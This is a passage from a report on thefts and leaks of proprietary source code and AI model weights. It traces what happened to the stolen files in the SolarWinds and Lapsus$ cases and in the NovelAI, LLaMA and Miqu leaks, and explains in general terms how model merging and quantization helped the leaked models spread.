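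In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in an update to a network management program used by thousands of organizations, including Microsoft. Microsoft said in its final report, in February 2021, that in nearly all the code repositories the intruders accessed, they had viewed only a few files, which they found by searching. It said they had also downloaded small parts of the source code for three products: the cloud service Azure, the email server Exchange and Intune, which manages employees' devices. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code, rather than studying it for flaws. Once Microsoft replaces a stolen password, the copied code loses much of its value.

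The same Russian service returned in November 2023, guessed the password of an old test account, and then read the email of senior Microsoft staff. In March 2024 Microsoft told investors that the hackers had used information from those emails to get into some of its source code repositories. Microsoft has not said that they copied any code, so this case should count as unauthorized access, with theft unconfirmed.

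F5 is the clearest theft of the four. The company said in its October 2025 filing that the hackers had repeatedly downloaded files over a long period, and that some of the files described flaws in BIG-IP that it was still working on. It said it knew of no critical flaws among them. Even so, such files save a spy much of the work of finding flaws.

The companies announced these four cases themselves, whereas the older leaks in this section mostly became known because somebody published the files. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how thieves behave than of how often each kind of theft happens. We try to correct for unseen thefts in a later section.

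### Why a state keeps the code to itself

A spy agency that steals source code usually wants to use it to break into other people's computers. Its analysts look for a flaw the maker has missed and write an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to break in. The exploit works until the maker finds and fixes the flaw and customers install the fix. For a product like BIG-IP, one good flaw could be worth more to a government than anything it might earn by selling the code.

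Publication would destroy much of that value. Once the files appeared online, the maker would know what it had lost and could search the same code for flaws. Independent researchers would search it too, and some would report what they found. Symantec started patching two weeks before its pcAnywhere code came out because it expected the release. F5 issued fixes for 44 flaws on the day it announced its breach, though no copy of the stolen code was public. Any hackers who had hoped to use those flaws then had to find customers who had not updated.

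A government that published stolen code would also reveal the break-in. A single posted file would have ended the hackers' long stay in F5's network. Rival agencies and criminals would get the code too, and might use it to attack the government's own companies. An extortionist accepts these risks because threatening to publish is his only way of getting paid, but a government has a budget and doesn't need the money.

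Microsoft's Government Security Program gives some governments legal access to the Windows source code. Russia and China joined it in 2003. But Microsoft knows who takes part and sets the conditions, so an agency that wants to study Windows without Microsoft's knowledge still has a reason to steal the code.

States do publish stolen material when publishing it hurts their opponent. Russian military intelligence passed the emails of American Democrats to WikiLeaks in 2016 because it wanted voters to read them. Publishing source code would rarely have the same effect, since hardly any voters would read it. A state might still release some to humiliate a company or cause a rush of attacks, but that hasn't happened so far in any of the four cases here.

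An agency's copy can still become public. Employees may take files, and other hackers have stolen attack tools from agencies. In 2022, between the two Russian intrusions at Microsoft, a group that wanted attention stole more of the company's source code and put it online.

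## The Lapsus$ thefts of 2022

A group calling itself Lapsus$ put Microsoft's source code online in 2022. It boasted about its break-ins, and prosecutors and a US government panel have since examined them. Most lists of thefts mix many kinds of thieves, but with Lapsus$ anyone can check what happened to the files taken from each of a single group's best-known victims.

### Who they were and what they wanted

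The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a panel of officials and company security experts that studied serious cyberattacks. It put Lapsus$ at 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, some of them teenagers. It received no evidence that a government was behind the group. Lapsus$ attacked dozens of companies and public agencies between late 2021 and late 2022, mostly getting in by deceiving people or using stolen passwords.

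Lapsus$ said that it only wanted money, but it often demanded a payment and then didn't pursue it. Researchers who spoke to the Board suggested that fame, amusement and politics also motivated the group. It ran a public channel on the messaging app Telegram, where tens of thousands of followers could read its announcements and vote on whom it should attack next. In March 2022 it asked them whose data it should publish, with the phone company Vodafone, the online marketplace Mercado Libre and the Portuguese media company Impresa as the options. Vodafone won the vote, but no public copy of its code is known.

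It isn't clear whether Lapsus$ made any money from its victims. The FBI told the Board that it knew of no sales of stolen data by the group and had found no evidence of ransom payments, though it couldn't rule out secret ones. Other experts said that some victims had paid. If so, some files may have stayed private because their owners paid the group not to publish them, and neither side would have had a reason to disclose the payment.

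### Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft

The American chip designer Nvidia discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022. About a week later it said the hackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information, and had begun to leak it. Lapsus$ claimed to have one terabyte. Within days it released a first archive of about 20 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the claimed amount, according to press reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the total released at about 150 gigabytes, or 15 percent. The larger figure may include later batches, or may measure the files after unpacking.

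Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove a restriction that slowed some of its graphics cards when people used them to mine cryptocurrency. It also demanded that the company publish the source code of its drivers, the programs that let a computer control the cards. When Nvidia didn't comply, the group offered to sell a way around the restriction for $1 million and a share of the buyer's proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anybody bought it.

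The released files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which a company uses to mark a program as its own. Other criminals then used them to sign malicious software so that it looked like Nvidia's. The signatures let investigators trace this misuse to the leak, which they can't do for most uses of stolen code.

Nobody has accounted for the other 850 gigabytes. The thieves may have kept or lost them, or exaggerated how much they had.

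Lapsus$ posted 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data as a torrent on 4 March. Three days later Samsung confirmed that the stolen data included source code for its Galaxy phones and tablets, but no personal information about customers or employees. Samsung hasn't given a date for the theft, so the delay before publication is unknown.

On 20 March the group posted a picture that appeared to show the inside of one of Microsoft's code stores. A day or so later it released about 37 gigabytes from more than 250 projects. It claimed this included 90 percent of the code for the search engine Bing, and a little under half of the code for Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft said the hackers had compromised a single account. It was already investigating that account when Lapsus$ announced the break-in. The announcement helped Microsoft interrupt the hackers before they had finished copying,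 a risk that a group interested mainly in the code would not have taken.

### T-Mobile, Okta and Uber

Lapsus$ also stole source code from the phone company T-Mobile in March 2022 but never announced it. The journalist Brian Krebs revealed the theft that April, after obtaining the group's private chats. The members had copied more than 30,000 repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their projects, to a rented server. They discovered that the FBI had seized the server and that nobody had made a backup. They tried to copy everything again, but T-Mobile had cut off their access. The company told Krebs it had no evidence that the intruder had obtained anything of value. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing the FBI, lists a theft of source code from an unnamed telecommunications provider, presumably T-Mobile.

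T-Mobile's code is not known to have become public. The thieves lost their only copy before deciding whether to publish it, so the case is weak evidence of what they would have done.

At Okta, whose software handles logins for thousands of other companies, the hackers got in through a support contractor in January 2022. Lapsus$ published screenshots two months later. Okta first said that the breach might have affected as many as 366 customers, but concluded in April that the intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and had got into two customers' accounts. The Board says that the hackers reached tools containing source code and customer data. Okta hasn't said that they copied any code, so this case belongs with unauthorized access. (Somebody did copy Okta's source code in December 2022, but nobody has tied that theft to Lapsus$.)

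The ride-hailing company Uber blamed a hacker connected with Lapsus$ for a break-in in September 2022. Screenshots of its systems circulated within days. Uber said the hacker had downloaded internal messages and accessed or downloaded information about invoices, but its account mentions no stolen source code. Markovic (2026) reports in *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* that prosecutors said the hacker had also deleted data and sent employees a lewd picture, and that the attack had cost Uber more than $2.8 million.

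### Rockstar Games

Within days of the Uber attack, Arion Kurtaj, a 17-year-old member of Lapsus$ from Oxfordshire, posted 90 videos of the unfinished Grand Theft Auto VI on a fan forum under the name TeaPotUberHacker. The videos showed about 60 minutes of play, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hacker Arion Kurtaj Pleads Guilty to GTA 6 Hack, Other Cybercrimes* (2026). He also posted some source code files and tried to blackmail Rockstar by threatening to release more.

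The hackers said they had the source code of both Grand Theft Auto V and its unreleased successor, along with test versions, according to a later report in The Hindu. In September, GAMINGbible (2022) quoted the website Insider Gaming, which had seen proof only that the thieves had taken "significant parts" of GTA V's code. Rockstar said it expected no long-term effect on its projects.

GTA V's code was worth money because the game was still selling and had a large online mode, where cheats and modifications were in demand. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes an offer to sell a well-known game's code for at least $10,000, which excluded the other stolen games. TechSpot reported that Kurtaj was believed to have kept most of the GTA V code private and sold it to people who could profit from it, at rumoured prices of up to $50,000. These prices were far below the $1 million opening bid for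 CD Projekt Red's code. Nobody has published proof of a sale, but such low prices give a seller good reason to find several buyers, any of whom might publish the code.

The code came out on 24 December 2023, 15 months after the theft. By then Kurtaj had been in custody for more than a year, and three days earlier a judge had sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. The person who posted the files on Telegram, known as Phil, presented the release as a tribute to him. Shaikh, in *Purported GTA 5 source code distributed on Telegram*, read it as a protest. But vx-underground, which archives malicious software for researchers, said it had spoken to the leaker, who had received the code in August 2023 and wanted to stop swindlers from selling fake copies to modders. Several people had the code, so detaining Kurtaj did not prevent its release.

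Reporters disagreed about whether the public copy was complete. The download was about 4 gigabytes, but TechSpot mentioned a rumour that the full source code was about 200 gigabytes. HotHardware's *GTA 5 Source Code Reveals Treasure Trove Of Cancelled DLC* said the package held all the source code but none of the game's models, textures or sound. Both figures could be right, because source code takes up much less space than art and sound. Someone with the smaller package could study how the game works, but to rebuild it they would need the missing material, some of which comes with any purchased copy. SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023) described a failed attempt to authenticate the files, and Rockstar did not comment at the time.

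The full source code of GTA VI isn't known to have become public. The Board wrote in July 2023 that hackers had published the code of two of a gaming company's main titles, but it cited only the hacker's own forum post from September 2022. That post came with samples, so it isn't good evidence that the full code of either game was released. The files that appeared in December 2023 did include some GTA VI material. Insider Gaming's *GTA 5 Source Code, GTA 6 Code, and Bully 2 Files Leaked* reported new Python code, and Shaikh described a single Python script. Either would be a tiny part of such a game.

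GamesRadar+'s *New Rockstar leak allegedly reveals GTA 6 assets* reports that another collection of nearly 200 gigabytes appeared in September 2026, allegedly containing artwork and other assets from GTA VI. Its size matches the old rumour but doesn't show that it came from the 2022 theft. Two months later, CyberLeek released the finished GTA VI program without its source code.

### The Kurtaj case

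Kurtaj was on bail for earlier hacking when he broke into Rockstar. Police had moved him to a hotel to protect him from rival hackers and taken his computer. Psychiatrists found him unfit to stand trial because of severe autism, so in 2023 a jury decided only whether he had carried out the attacks. It found that he had, and the hospital order followed that December.

Doctors reassessed him in 2025 and found him fit to enter a plea, according to Xinhua's *GTA 6 hacker gets seven-year jail term* (2026). In January 2026 a court ruled that the hospital order could end, and prosecutors revived the original charges. On 16 November he pleaded guilty to four computer misuse offences, one of fraud and one of having a mobile phone in prison, where he was awaiting trial. He admitted attacking Rockstar, Uber, the digital bank Revolut and the telecoms company BT/EE. Seven other charges will "lie on file",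 which, Martin explains, means that prosecutors need a court's permission to pursue them.

On 23 November the judge sentenced Kurtaj to nine years, less two for his time in hospital. Kurtaj, by then 21, left custody the same day because he had already served long enough. He remains under supervision and can go back to prison if he breaks the conditions. The BBC reported that a five-year order also bars him from Telegram and Discord. The judge said that Rockstar had spent $1.5 million responding to the hack, according to The Express Tribune's *UK 'Grand Theft Auto VI' hacker gets 7-year sentence* (2026).

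The same 2023 jury convicted a second member, Thalha Jubair, then 17, of hacking Nvidia and threatening to release its intellectual property. He later attacked London's public transport operator with another group, Scattered Spider. In 2026, a court sentenced him to five and a half years in jail for the attack.

### What share became public

The table sets out the seven victims. Sizes are those that the thieves, the press or the Board reported.

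| Victim | What the thieves took | What became public | How soon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Proprietary files and staff logins, 1 TB by the thieves' count | 20 GB, rising to about 150 GB | First files within days | Partial release |
| Samsung | Source code for Galaxy devices | 190 GB | Date of theft unknown | Public release |
| Microsoft | Source code from over 250 projects | 37 GB | About a day after the first boast | Public release |
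| T-Mobile | Source code from over 30,000 repositories | Nothing known | None so far | Not public; the FBI seized the copy |
| Okta | No code, as far as is known | Screenshots | Two months | Not a code theft |
| Uber | Internal messages, perhaps invoice data | Screenshots | Days | Not a code theft |
| Rockstar | GTA V code, GTA VI videos, perhaps GTA VI code | Videos and samples, then the GTA V code | Days, then 15 months | Partial release |

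Five of the seven were thefts of source code or similar technical files. The group published everything it is known to have taken from Samsung and Microsoft, so the public share is two in five, or 40 percent. Counting Rockstar, because anyone can now get GTA V's code, raises the share to 60 percent. Also counting Nvidia, because a fraction of its stolen files became public, raises it to 80 percent.

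Counting other victims changes these shares somewhat. At the end of March 2022, Lapsus$ released 70 gigabytes of source code and other files from the software company Globant. With Globant included, the strictest share is three in six and the loosest is five in six. Lapsus$ also claimed to have 200 gigabytes of Vodafone's code, and Mercado Libre confirmed that someone had accessed part of its source code, but neither company's code is known to have become public. If both were real thefts, the shares fall to three in eight and five in eight. Because the Cyber Safety Review Board studied a wider circle of hackers, it also lists the theft from Electronic Arts, which this report already counts among the games thefts.

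The public share is lower when measured by volume. Of the five, only Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft have usable figures for both what the group took and what it released. The group took about 1,227 gigabytes from these three and released 377, or 31 percent. If only the first 20 gigabytes released from Nvidia are counted, the share is 20 percent.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the amount taken from Nvidia. If the thieves exaggerated and took only 250 gigabytes from the company, the same releases would amount to 79 percent of the total. The figures for Samsung and Microsoft are also probably too high, because they assume that the thieves kept nothing back. In any case, size is a poor measure of importance. The 4 gigabytes from Rockstar may hold all of GTA V's source code, while a few hours of high-quality video can take up more space. The count by victim is cruder, but it comes closer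 to measuring whether outsiders got something they could use.

### A group that wanted an audience

Lapsus$ published so much because it benefited from doing so. Researchers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that shaming famous companies raised the group's standing among other criminals. Each release also made its next threat more believable and gave its followers something to talk about. An engineer who takes files to a new employer gains none of these benefits from publishing them, and publication would do a spy agency serious harm.

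Two thefts of Microsoft's source code show how much the thief affects whether stolen code becomes public. Russian intelligence officers downloaded parts of it during the SolarWinds attack, and no public copy has surfaced in more than five years. Lapsus$ published the code it stole almost immediately. The stolen files differed, but both sets came from Microsoft, so the company's security is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

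Even for Lapsus$, the list overrepresents thefts that became public. The Board counted dozens of attacks and complained of "chronic underreporting" by companies, so some victims may never have reported theirs. Outsiders learned of the T-Mobile theft only because somebody leaked the group's chats. Any quiet thefts by other members, or unnoticed private sales, would lower the share of thefts that became public.

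Five thefts by one small group are also weaker evidence for any overall estimate than five by unconnected thieves, because the same few people made most of the decisions and one arrest could change several outcomes. British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022, and the last known message on the group's public channel came on 30 March. If those arrests had come a month earlier, the Samsung and Microsoft files might not have become public.

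## The NovelAI breach of October 2022

In October 2022, a few weeks after the first Rockstar leak, somebody broke into the company behind NovelAI, a subscription website, and took the weights of its image generator. The stolen files included a finished model that anyone with a suitable graphics card could use to make pictures, whereas most of the thefts in the earlier sections were of source code, which takes a programmer to use.

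### What NovelAI sold

The Delaware-based company Anlatan launched NovelAI, a story-writing tool, in June 2021. On 3 October 2022 it added a service that generated anime-style images from text descriptions. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that subscriptions cost between $10 and $25 a month. The cheapest covered about 200 ordinary images, and the most expensive allowed unlimited images.

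Anlatan built its image model from Stable Diffusion, whose developers had put the weights online for anyone to download that August. Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Anlatan trained it further on anime pictures, many of them from Danbooru, a website where fans repost artists' work and label it with detailed tags. The artists had not agreed to this, and Danbooru's operators said they had nothing to do with NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing.

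NovelAI described its changes to Stable Diffusion in a blog post that October. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures cropped to a square, so it often produced pictures of people without heads or feet. NovelAI instead sorted its training pictures by shape and cropped them very little. It also tripled the maximum length of a prompt and developed "hypernetworks", small extra networks that steer the model towards a particular subject or style.

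### From the breach to the torrent

NovelAI announced on Twitter that somebody had broken into Anlatan's GitHub repository and that source code had leaked. The Japanese website Gigazine, quoted in the encyclopedia article *NovelAI*, dated the announcement to 6 October, three days after the image service opened. Zhang and colleagues date the attack to the same day and write that the hackers released the model and its training code through a "shared seed", presumably a torrent. Another Japanese site, ASCII.jp, dated the leak to 8 October. If the intruder got in on the 6th, the files were public within about two days.

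The announcement, as Gigazine reported it, mentioned only source code, but Anlatan's later complaints to other companies confirm that weights had leaked too. The release contained at least these things:

- the weights of the anime image model, in what programmers call checkpoint files;
- the code that Anlatan had used to train it;
- parts of the software that ran the paid service, including a program called hydra.

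According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a hobbyist's guide, data from the leak also indicated that Anlatan had removed artists' names from the tags in its dataset before training.

Nobody has publicly identified the thief, and ASCII.jp noted in December 2022 that the method of the break-in was still not public. No ransom demand or auction is known. The hackers who stole from Electronic Arts and CD Projekt Red spent weeks or months trying to get paid, so the quick release of NovelAI's files suggests that the thief never seriously tried to sell them. But the motive could have been anything from a grudge to a wish to give people free copies.

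### Why people could use it at once

The model was small. One copy later uploaded to Hugging Face takes up 4.27 gigabytes, about as much as a film. NovelAI's version of Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary gaming computer, as the original already did, and produced a picture in seconds. One package for running the leaked model had "lowvram" in its name, apparently because its author meant it for graphics cards with little memory (VRAM).

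Compatible software existed too. Stable Diffusion had been available to hobbyists for six weeks by then, and they had written free programs for it, including a popular interface by a developer called AUTOMATIC1111. NovelAI's model was built in almost the same way, so these programs needed few changes to run it. According to the instructions NovelAI published when it released the model years later, the user copies some missing parts from the original Stable Diffusion and changes one setting, so that the program interprets the description using the second-to-last layer of the text-processing network rather than the last.

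Many people wanted anime pictures. By 13 October, a week after the breach, users of the Japanese art site Pixiv had posted 2,111 works tagged with NovelAI's name, though some of these must have come from paying customers. Few people who downloaded the files seem to have had much sympathy for the company. When someone complained on Hugging Face about copies of the model, another user asked whether training on artists' work without permission wasn't also piracy.

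The leak's best-documented effect was in China, where payment, language and policy barriers had kept most people from using foreign image generators, according to Zhang and colleagues. The leaked model and tutorials for it spread quickly on Chinese social media. The researchers collected 197,068 records, covering January 2022 to February 2023, from a large Chinese website where customers commission art. They compared orders for anime character portraits, which the model could draw, with orders for wallpapers, which they assumed it could not. They report that after the leak the average price of the portraits fell by 64 percent relative to wallpapers, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

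Those three figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 percent fall in prices and a 121 percent rise in orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, a common way to report such estimates. In that case prices fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. Either way the market changed a lot, mostly through cheap personal orders, and artists who had joined the site before the leak still won 97 percent of the work. Stable Diffusion, which was also new and free, may have caused some of the change, although the comparison with wallpapers should remove part of that effect.

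### Merged models

Hobbyists soon combined the leaked weights with other models. The simplest kind of merge is a weighted average. Two models descended from Stable Diffusion contain the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a program can go through both files and average each pair of numbers:

merged weight = (1 − α) × weight in model A + α × weight in model B

Here α is the share given to model B. If a weight is 0.20 in model A and 0.40 in model B, a merge with α = 0.3 sets it to 0.26. Merging needs no training and takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer. It works because both models started from the same weights, so corresponding weights still serve roughly the same function. Averaging two models that started from different random weights would normally produce a useless model.

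A merged model can draw on what both original models learned, so someone could combine NovelAI's ability to draw anime faces with another model's ability to render lighting. The result is a new file under a new name, which other people can merge again. If half of a model comes from the stolen weights and somebody merges it equally with an unrelated one, the stolen share falls to a quarter. After a few merges, only people who know which models were combined, and in what proportions, can tell what the file contains.

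It is therefore hard to prove which models descend from the leak. An anonymous Hugging Face user called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel alleged that the stolen model had gone into two popular anime models, Anything V4.0 and AbyssOrangeMix2. The complaint is not proof, and the username suggests that the user was campaigning rather than investigating. If the complaint is right about Anything V4.0, part of NovelAI's work was still in use years later. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) tests that model and its successor, V4.5.

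Merging also makes a stolen model harder to remove. A website can search for exact copies of a known file, but a merged file won't match, because nearly every number in it is different. It is also unclear whether Anlatan could claim copyright in an average of its weights and somebody else's, and Anlatan did not raise the question in its complaints to Google and GitHub.

### Takedown notices

Anlatan used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that generally protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material after a valid complaint. On 12 November 2022, five weeks after the leak, the company sent Google two notices about notebooks on Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers. With a notebook set up to use the leaked weights, people could run the model without a graphics card of their own. Anlatan wrote that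 the notebooks were distributing leaked checkpoint files and that the purpose of one was clear from its title.

A Hugging Face user later pasted both notices into a thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, whose title alleges copyright infringement by Anything V3.0, another anime model. Other users called the thread spam and said that Anlatan had sent no complaint about that model. The pasted notices concern only the notebooks, which supports the users' claim.

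NovelAI also complained to Hugging Face on 22 November, according to the site's public list, *takedown-notices*. Hugging Face had little experience with such requests. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that the site had published no principles for judging uploaded models, and that a year later it still listed only ten takedown requests from governments and companies.

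GitHub (2022) published the most detailed complaint, dated 30 November. In it, Anlatan asked GitHub to remove the "lowvram" package and 23 copies by other users. Anlatan said the package linked to the leaked files and contained code from hydra, and that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. The original package was by then called "ImageAI", but 16 of the 23 copies still had "NovelAI" in their names, so the owner had apparently renamed it to attract less attention. GitHub gave some or all of the owners a chance to change their projects before it disabled anything.

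The notices made the model harder to find on the big American sites, but they could not remove the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded, and they did not stop new uploads. Someone uploaded the 4.27-gigabyte copy to Hugging Face in about 2023, after NovelAI's complaint, under the label "NovelAI Leak", and it was still there in September 2025.

### What NovelAI lost

Anlatan lost exclusive use of its new product within days of launching it. It has not published an estimate of the damage, so nobody outside the company can say how many people downloaded the model instead of subscribing. Subscribing still had advantages, since the website required no graphics card or technical knowledge and came with the story-writing tool.

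The company survived largely by training better models. In November 2023 it launched its third version, V3, which was based on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024, *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*). According to the hobbyist's guide, V3 produced bigger pictures than the leaked model and could imitate particular artists, which the leaked model could do only with add-ons. NovelAI offered these improvements only to paying customers. By June 2024, in *anniversary 2024* (2024), the company was thanking customers for letting it enlarge its team and its research.

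Starting with V4, Anlatan trained its own models from scratch instead of relying on public ones. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, training the latest, V5, took 268,000 hours of Nvidia B200 chip time, or about 30 years on a single chip. Someone who stole V5 would therefore get much more that isn't freely available than the 2022 thief did.

On 20 August 2024, 22 months after the breach, Anlatan posted the weights of its first anime model on Hugging Face "for research and personal use", according to the history of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. The hobbyist's guide also calls the leaked model V1, so this was probably the same model or a closely related one. The licence forbids commercial use. The company has since released its second anime model and an early model for drawing animal characters on the same terms, after retiring them from its website. Its descriptions of these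 releases did not mention the theft, and by then the models were too old to compete with the ones it was selling.

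## LLaMA and Miqu, leaked by people who had been given access

The two best-known leaks of language models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break in, unlike in the NovelAI theft. Both cases still count as thefts because the publication was unauthorized.

### Meta's 4,000 researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society to apply for copies, which Meta would grant "on a case-by-case basis" under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it wanted researchers without huge computers to be able to study why language models produce false or offensive text.

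Meta seems to have limited access to LLaMA as a compromise. Its researchers in Paris had wanted to release the model openly, but its legal and policy teams objected that people might misuse it and that Meta would take the blame, according to The New York Times (2023). Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The Times does not say how many of the 4,000 already had the files when the model leaked.

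On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications for access, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, according to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* in Computing. Somebody else then submitted a pull request on GitHub proposing that Meta add the torrent to LLaMA's page.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found the torrent slow and looked through the files that had already downloaded. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Presser downloaded the models from Meta's servers and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a copy on a hosting service that didn't charge for downloads.

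Presser assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could find the leaker by checking its list. He doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. Meta never publicly named anyone.

Meta told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of sharing the model. It also sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies. Vice called the LLaMA leak the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. NovelAI's weights had leaked five months earlier, but from a much smaller company.

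Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. The leak did not change the licence, so people who respected the law still had to apply for access.

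In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model over the internet, which would have kept the weights on Meta's computers. People can still use a hosted model without permission, as some did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

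The senators were right that the leak was predictable. Meta had shared LLaMA with thousands of people and asked them not to pass it on, so the case is poor evidence about models whose weights never leave the developer's own machines.

### Quantization and Alpaca

Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser blamed the sample program that Meta supplied, which did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing a few settings, he found LLaMA close in quality to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that people could then use only over the internet.

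The larger versions still needed expensive hardware until 10 March, when the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest version on his laptop that night and the next size up in the morning. Within days other people had the smallest version working on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and on a phone. It was very slow on both, taking 10 seconds on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone to produce each word or piece of a word.

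Gerganov's program used quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision to make the file smaller. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, while four bits allow only 16. The program takes a small block of weights, picks 16 evenly spaced values that cover their range, and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the block runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the available values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. The program also stores the spacing for each block, which takes a little extra room.

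LLaMA's 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but Willison's quantized copy took up only 4. Rounding the weights makes a model somewhat worse, and more so with fewer bits, but a large model usually still works quite well at 4 or 5 bits. Quantization therefore lets many more people use a leaked model and makes it quicker to share.

The most famous early derivative was Alpaca, from Stanford University. LLaMA could only continue text, so a user who wanted to know about relativity had to write the beginning of an explanation and let the model finish it. The Stanford team trained it further to follow instructions. A Wikipedia article copied on iiab.live describes Alpaca as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, at modest cost. Stanford soon took down its public demo, which had given false and troubling answers. It also withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to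 Meta, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*.

Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak caused, because Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta had meant to give LLaMA to. A chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech is also weak evidence, because its maker, a 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. Some of what people did with the model in those weeks, good and bad, would have happened even if no recipient had leaked it.

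That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Some users think the leak pushed Meta to do this, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long argued for open release, so Meta might well have done it anyway.

### Miqu

An anonymous account named Miqu Dev uploaded Miqu to Hugging Face in January 2024. The model's description, *miqu 70b*, called the files "First model in the potential series" and said that users should format their messages as they would for Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Other users noticed that Miqu's answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as an online service. Some suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, since it had released an earlier model, Mixtral, as a bare torrent.

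On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the leaked model was Mistral's and blamed a customer's employee for the leak, in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had the computers to do so, because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He called the leaked model old and said its main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

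Mensch did not say why the customer had a copy. Companies with sensitive data often want to run a model on their own machines, which requires the supplier to hand over the weights in some form. Mistral still does this. It kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 private in 2025, but customers could install the model on their own hardware, with as few as four graphics processors (Willison, 2025). No public copy of that model is known.

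Mistral took the leak calmly. Mensch commented under the Hugging Face files that the uploader "might consider attribution", and did not ask for their removal. When a user argued in the thread *Ethical issue(s)* that Hugging Face should delete the files out of respect for Mistral, others replied that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. A takedown would have achieved little and irritated the hobbyists whose goodwill Mistral had earned with its free models. About a year later, the files were still on miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*.

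The three files were all quantized, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At 16 bits the model would have been about 138 gigabytes, so the largest file used between 5 and 6 bits per weight and the smallest about 3. The full-precision version never became public. A user called 152334H converted the largest file back to a 16-bit format, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, which made it easier to train further with standard tools. The conversion could not recover the precision lost to rounding. For example, a weight rounded from 0.337 to 0.3 comes back as 0.300.

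That was good enough for most purposes. The converted copy's page lists 25 further-trained versions and 50 merges. 152334H had attached a licence forbidding merges, but it is doubtful that 152334H had the authority to do so, because the model belonged to Mistral. Featherless AI, a commercial hosting service, has since offered one descendant, although its page *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix* describes the model as suitable only for personal use because of its origin.

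Miqu was one of the best language models that anyone could download in early 2024. In most of the tests that enthusiasts ran in the first days, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. It also beat Mistral Medium in some tests, and in one it came second only to GPT-4. However, people tend to share the most striking results. The converted copy later averaged 76.6 on a standard set of six tests and 28.8 on a harder set, which left much room for improvement.

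### What the watermark achieved

Mensch described the leaked copy as "watermarked" but did not say how. He probably meant that the model itself carried a mark that lets the owner recognize a copy and perhaps tell which customer received it, though the word often refers to a hidden pattern in the text a model writes.

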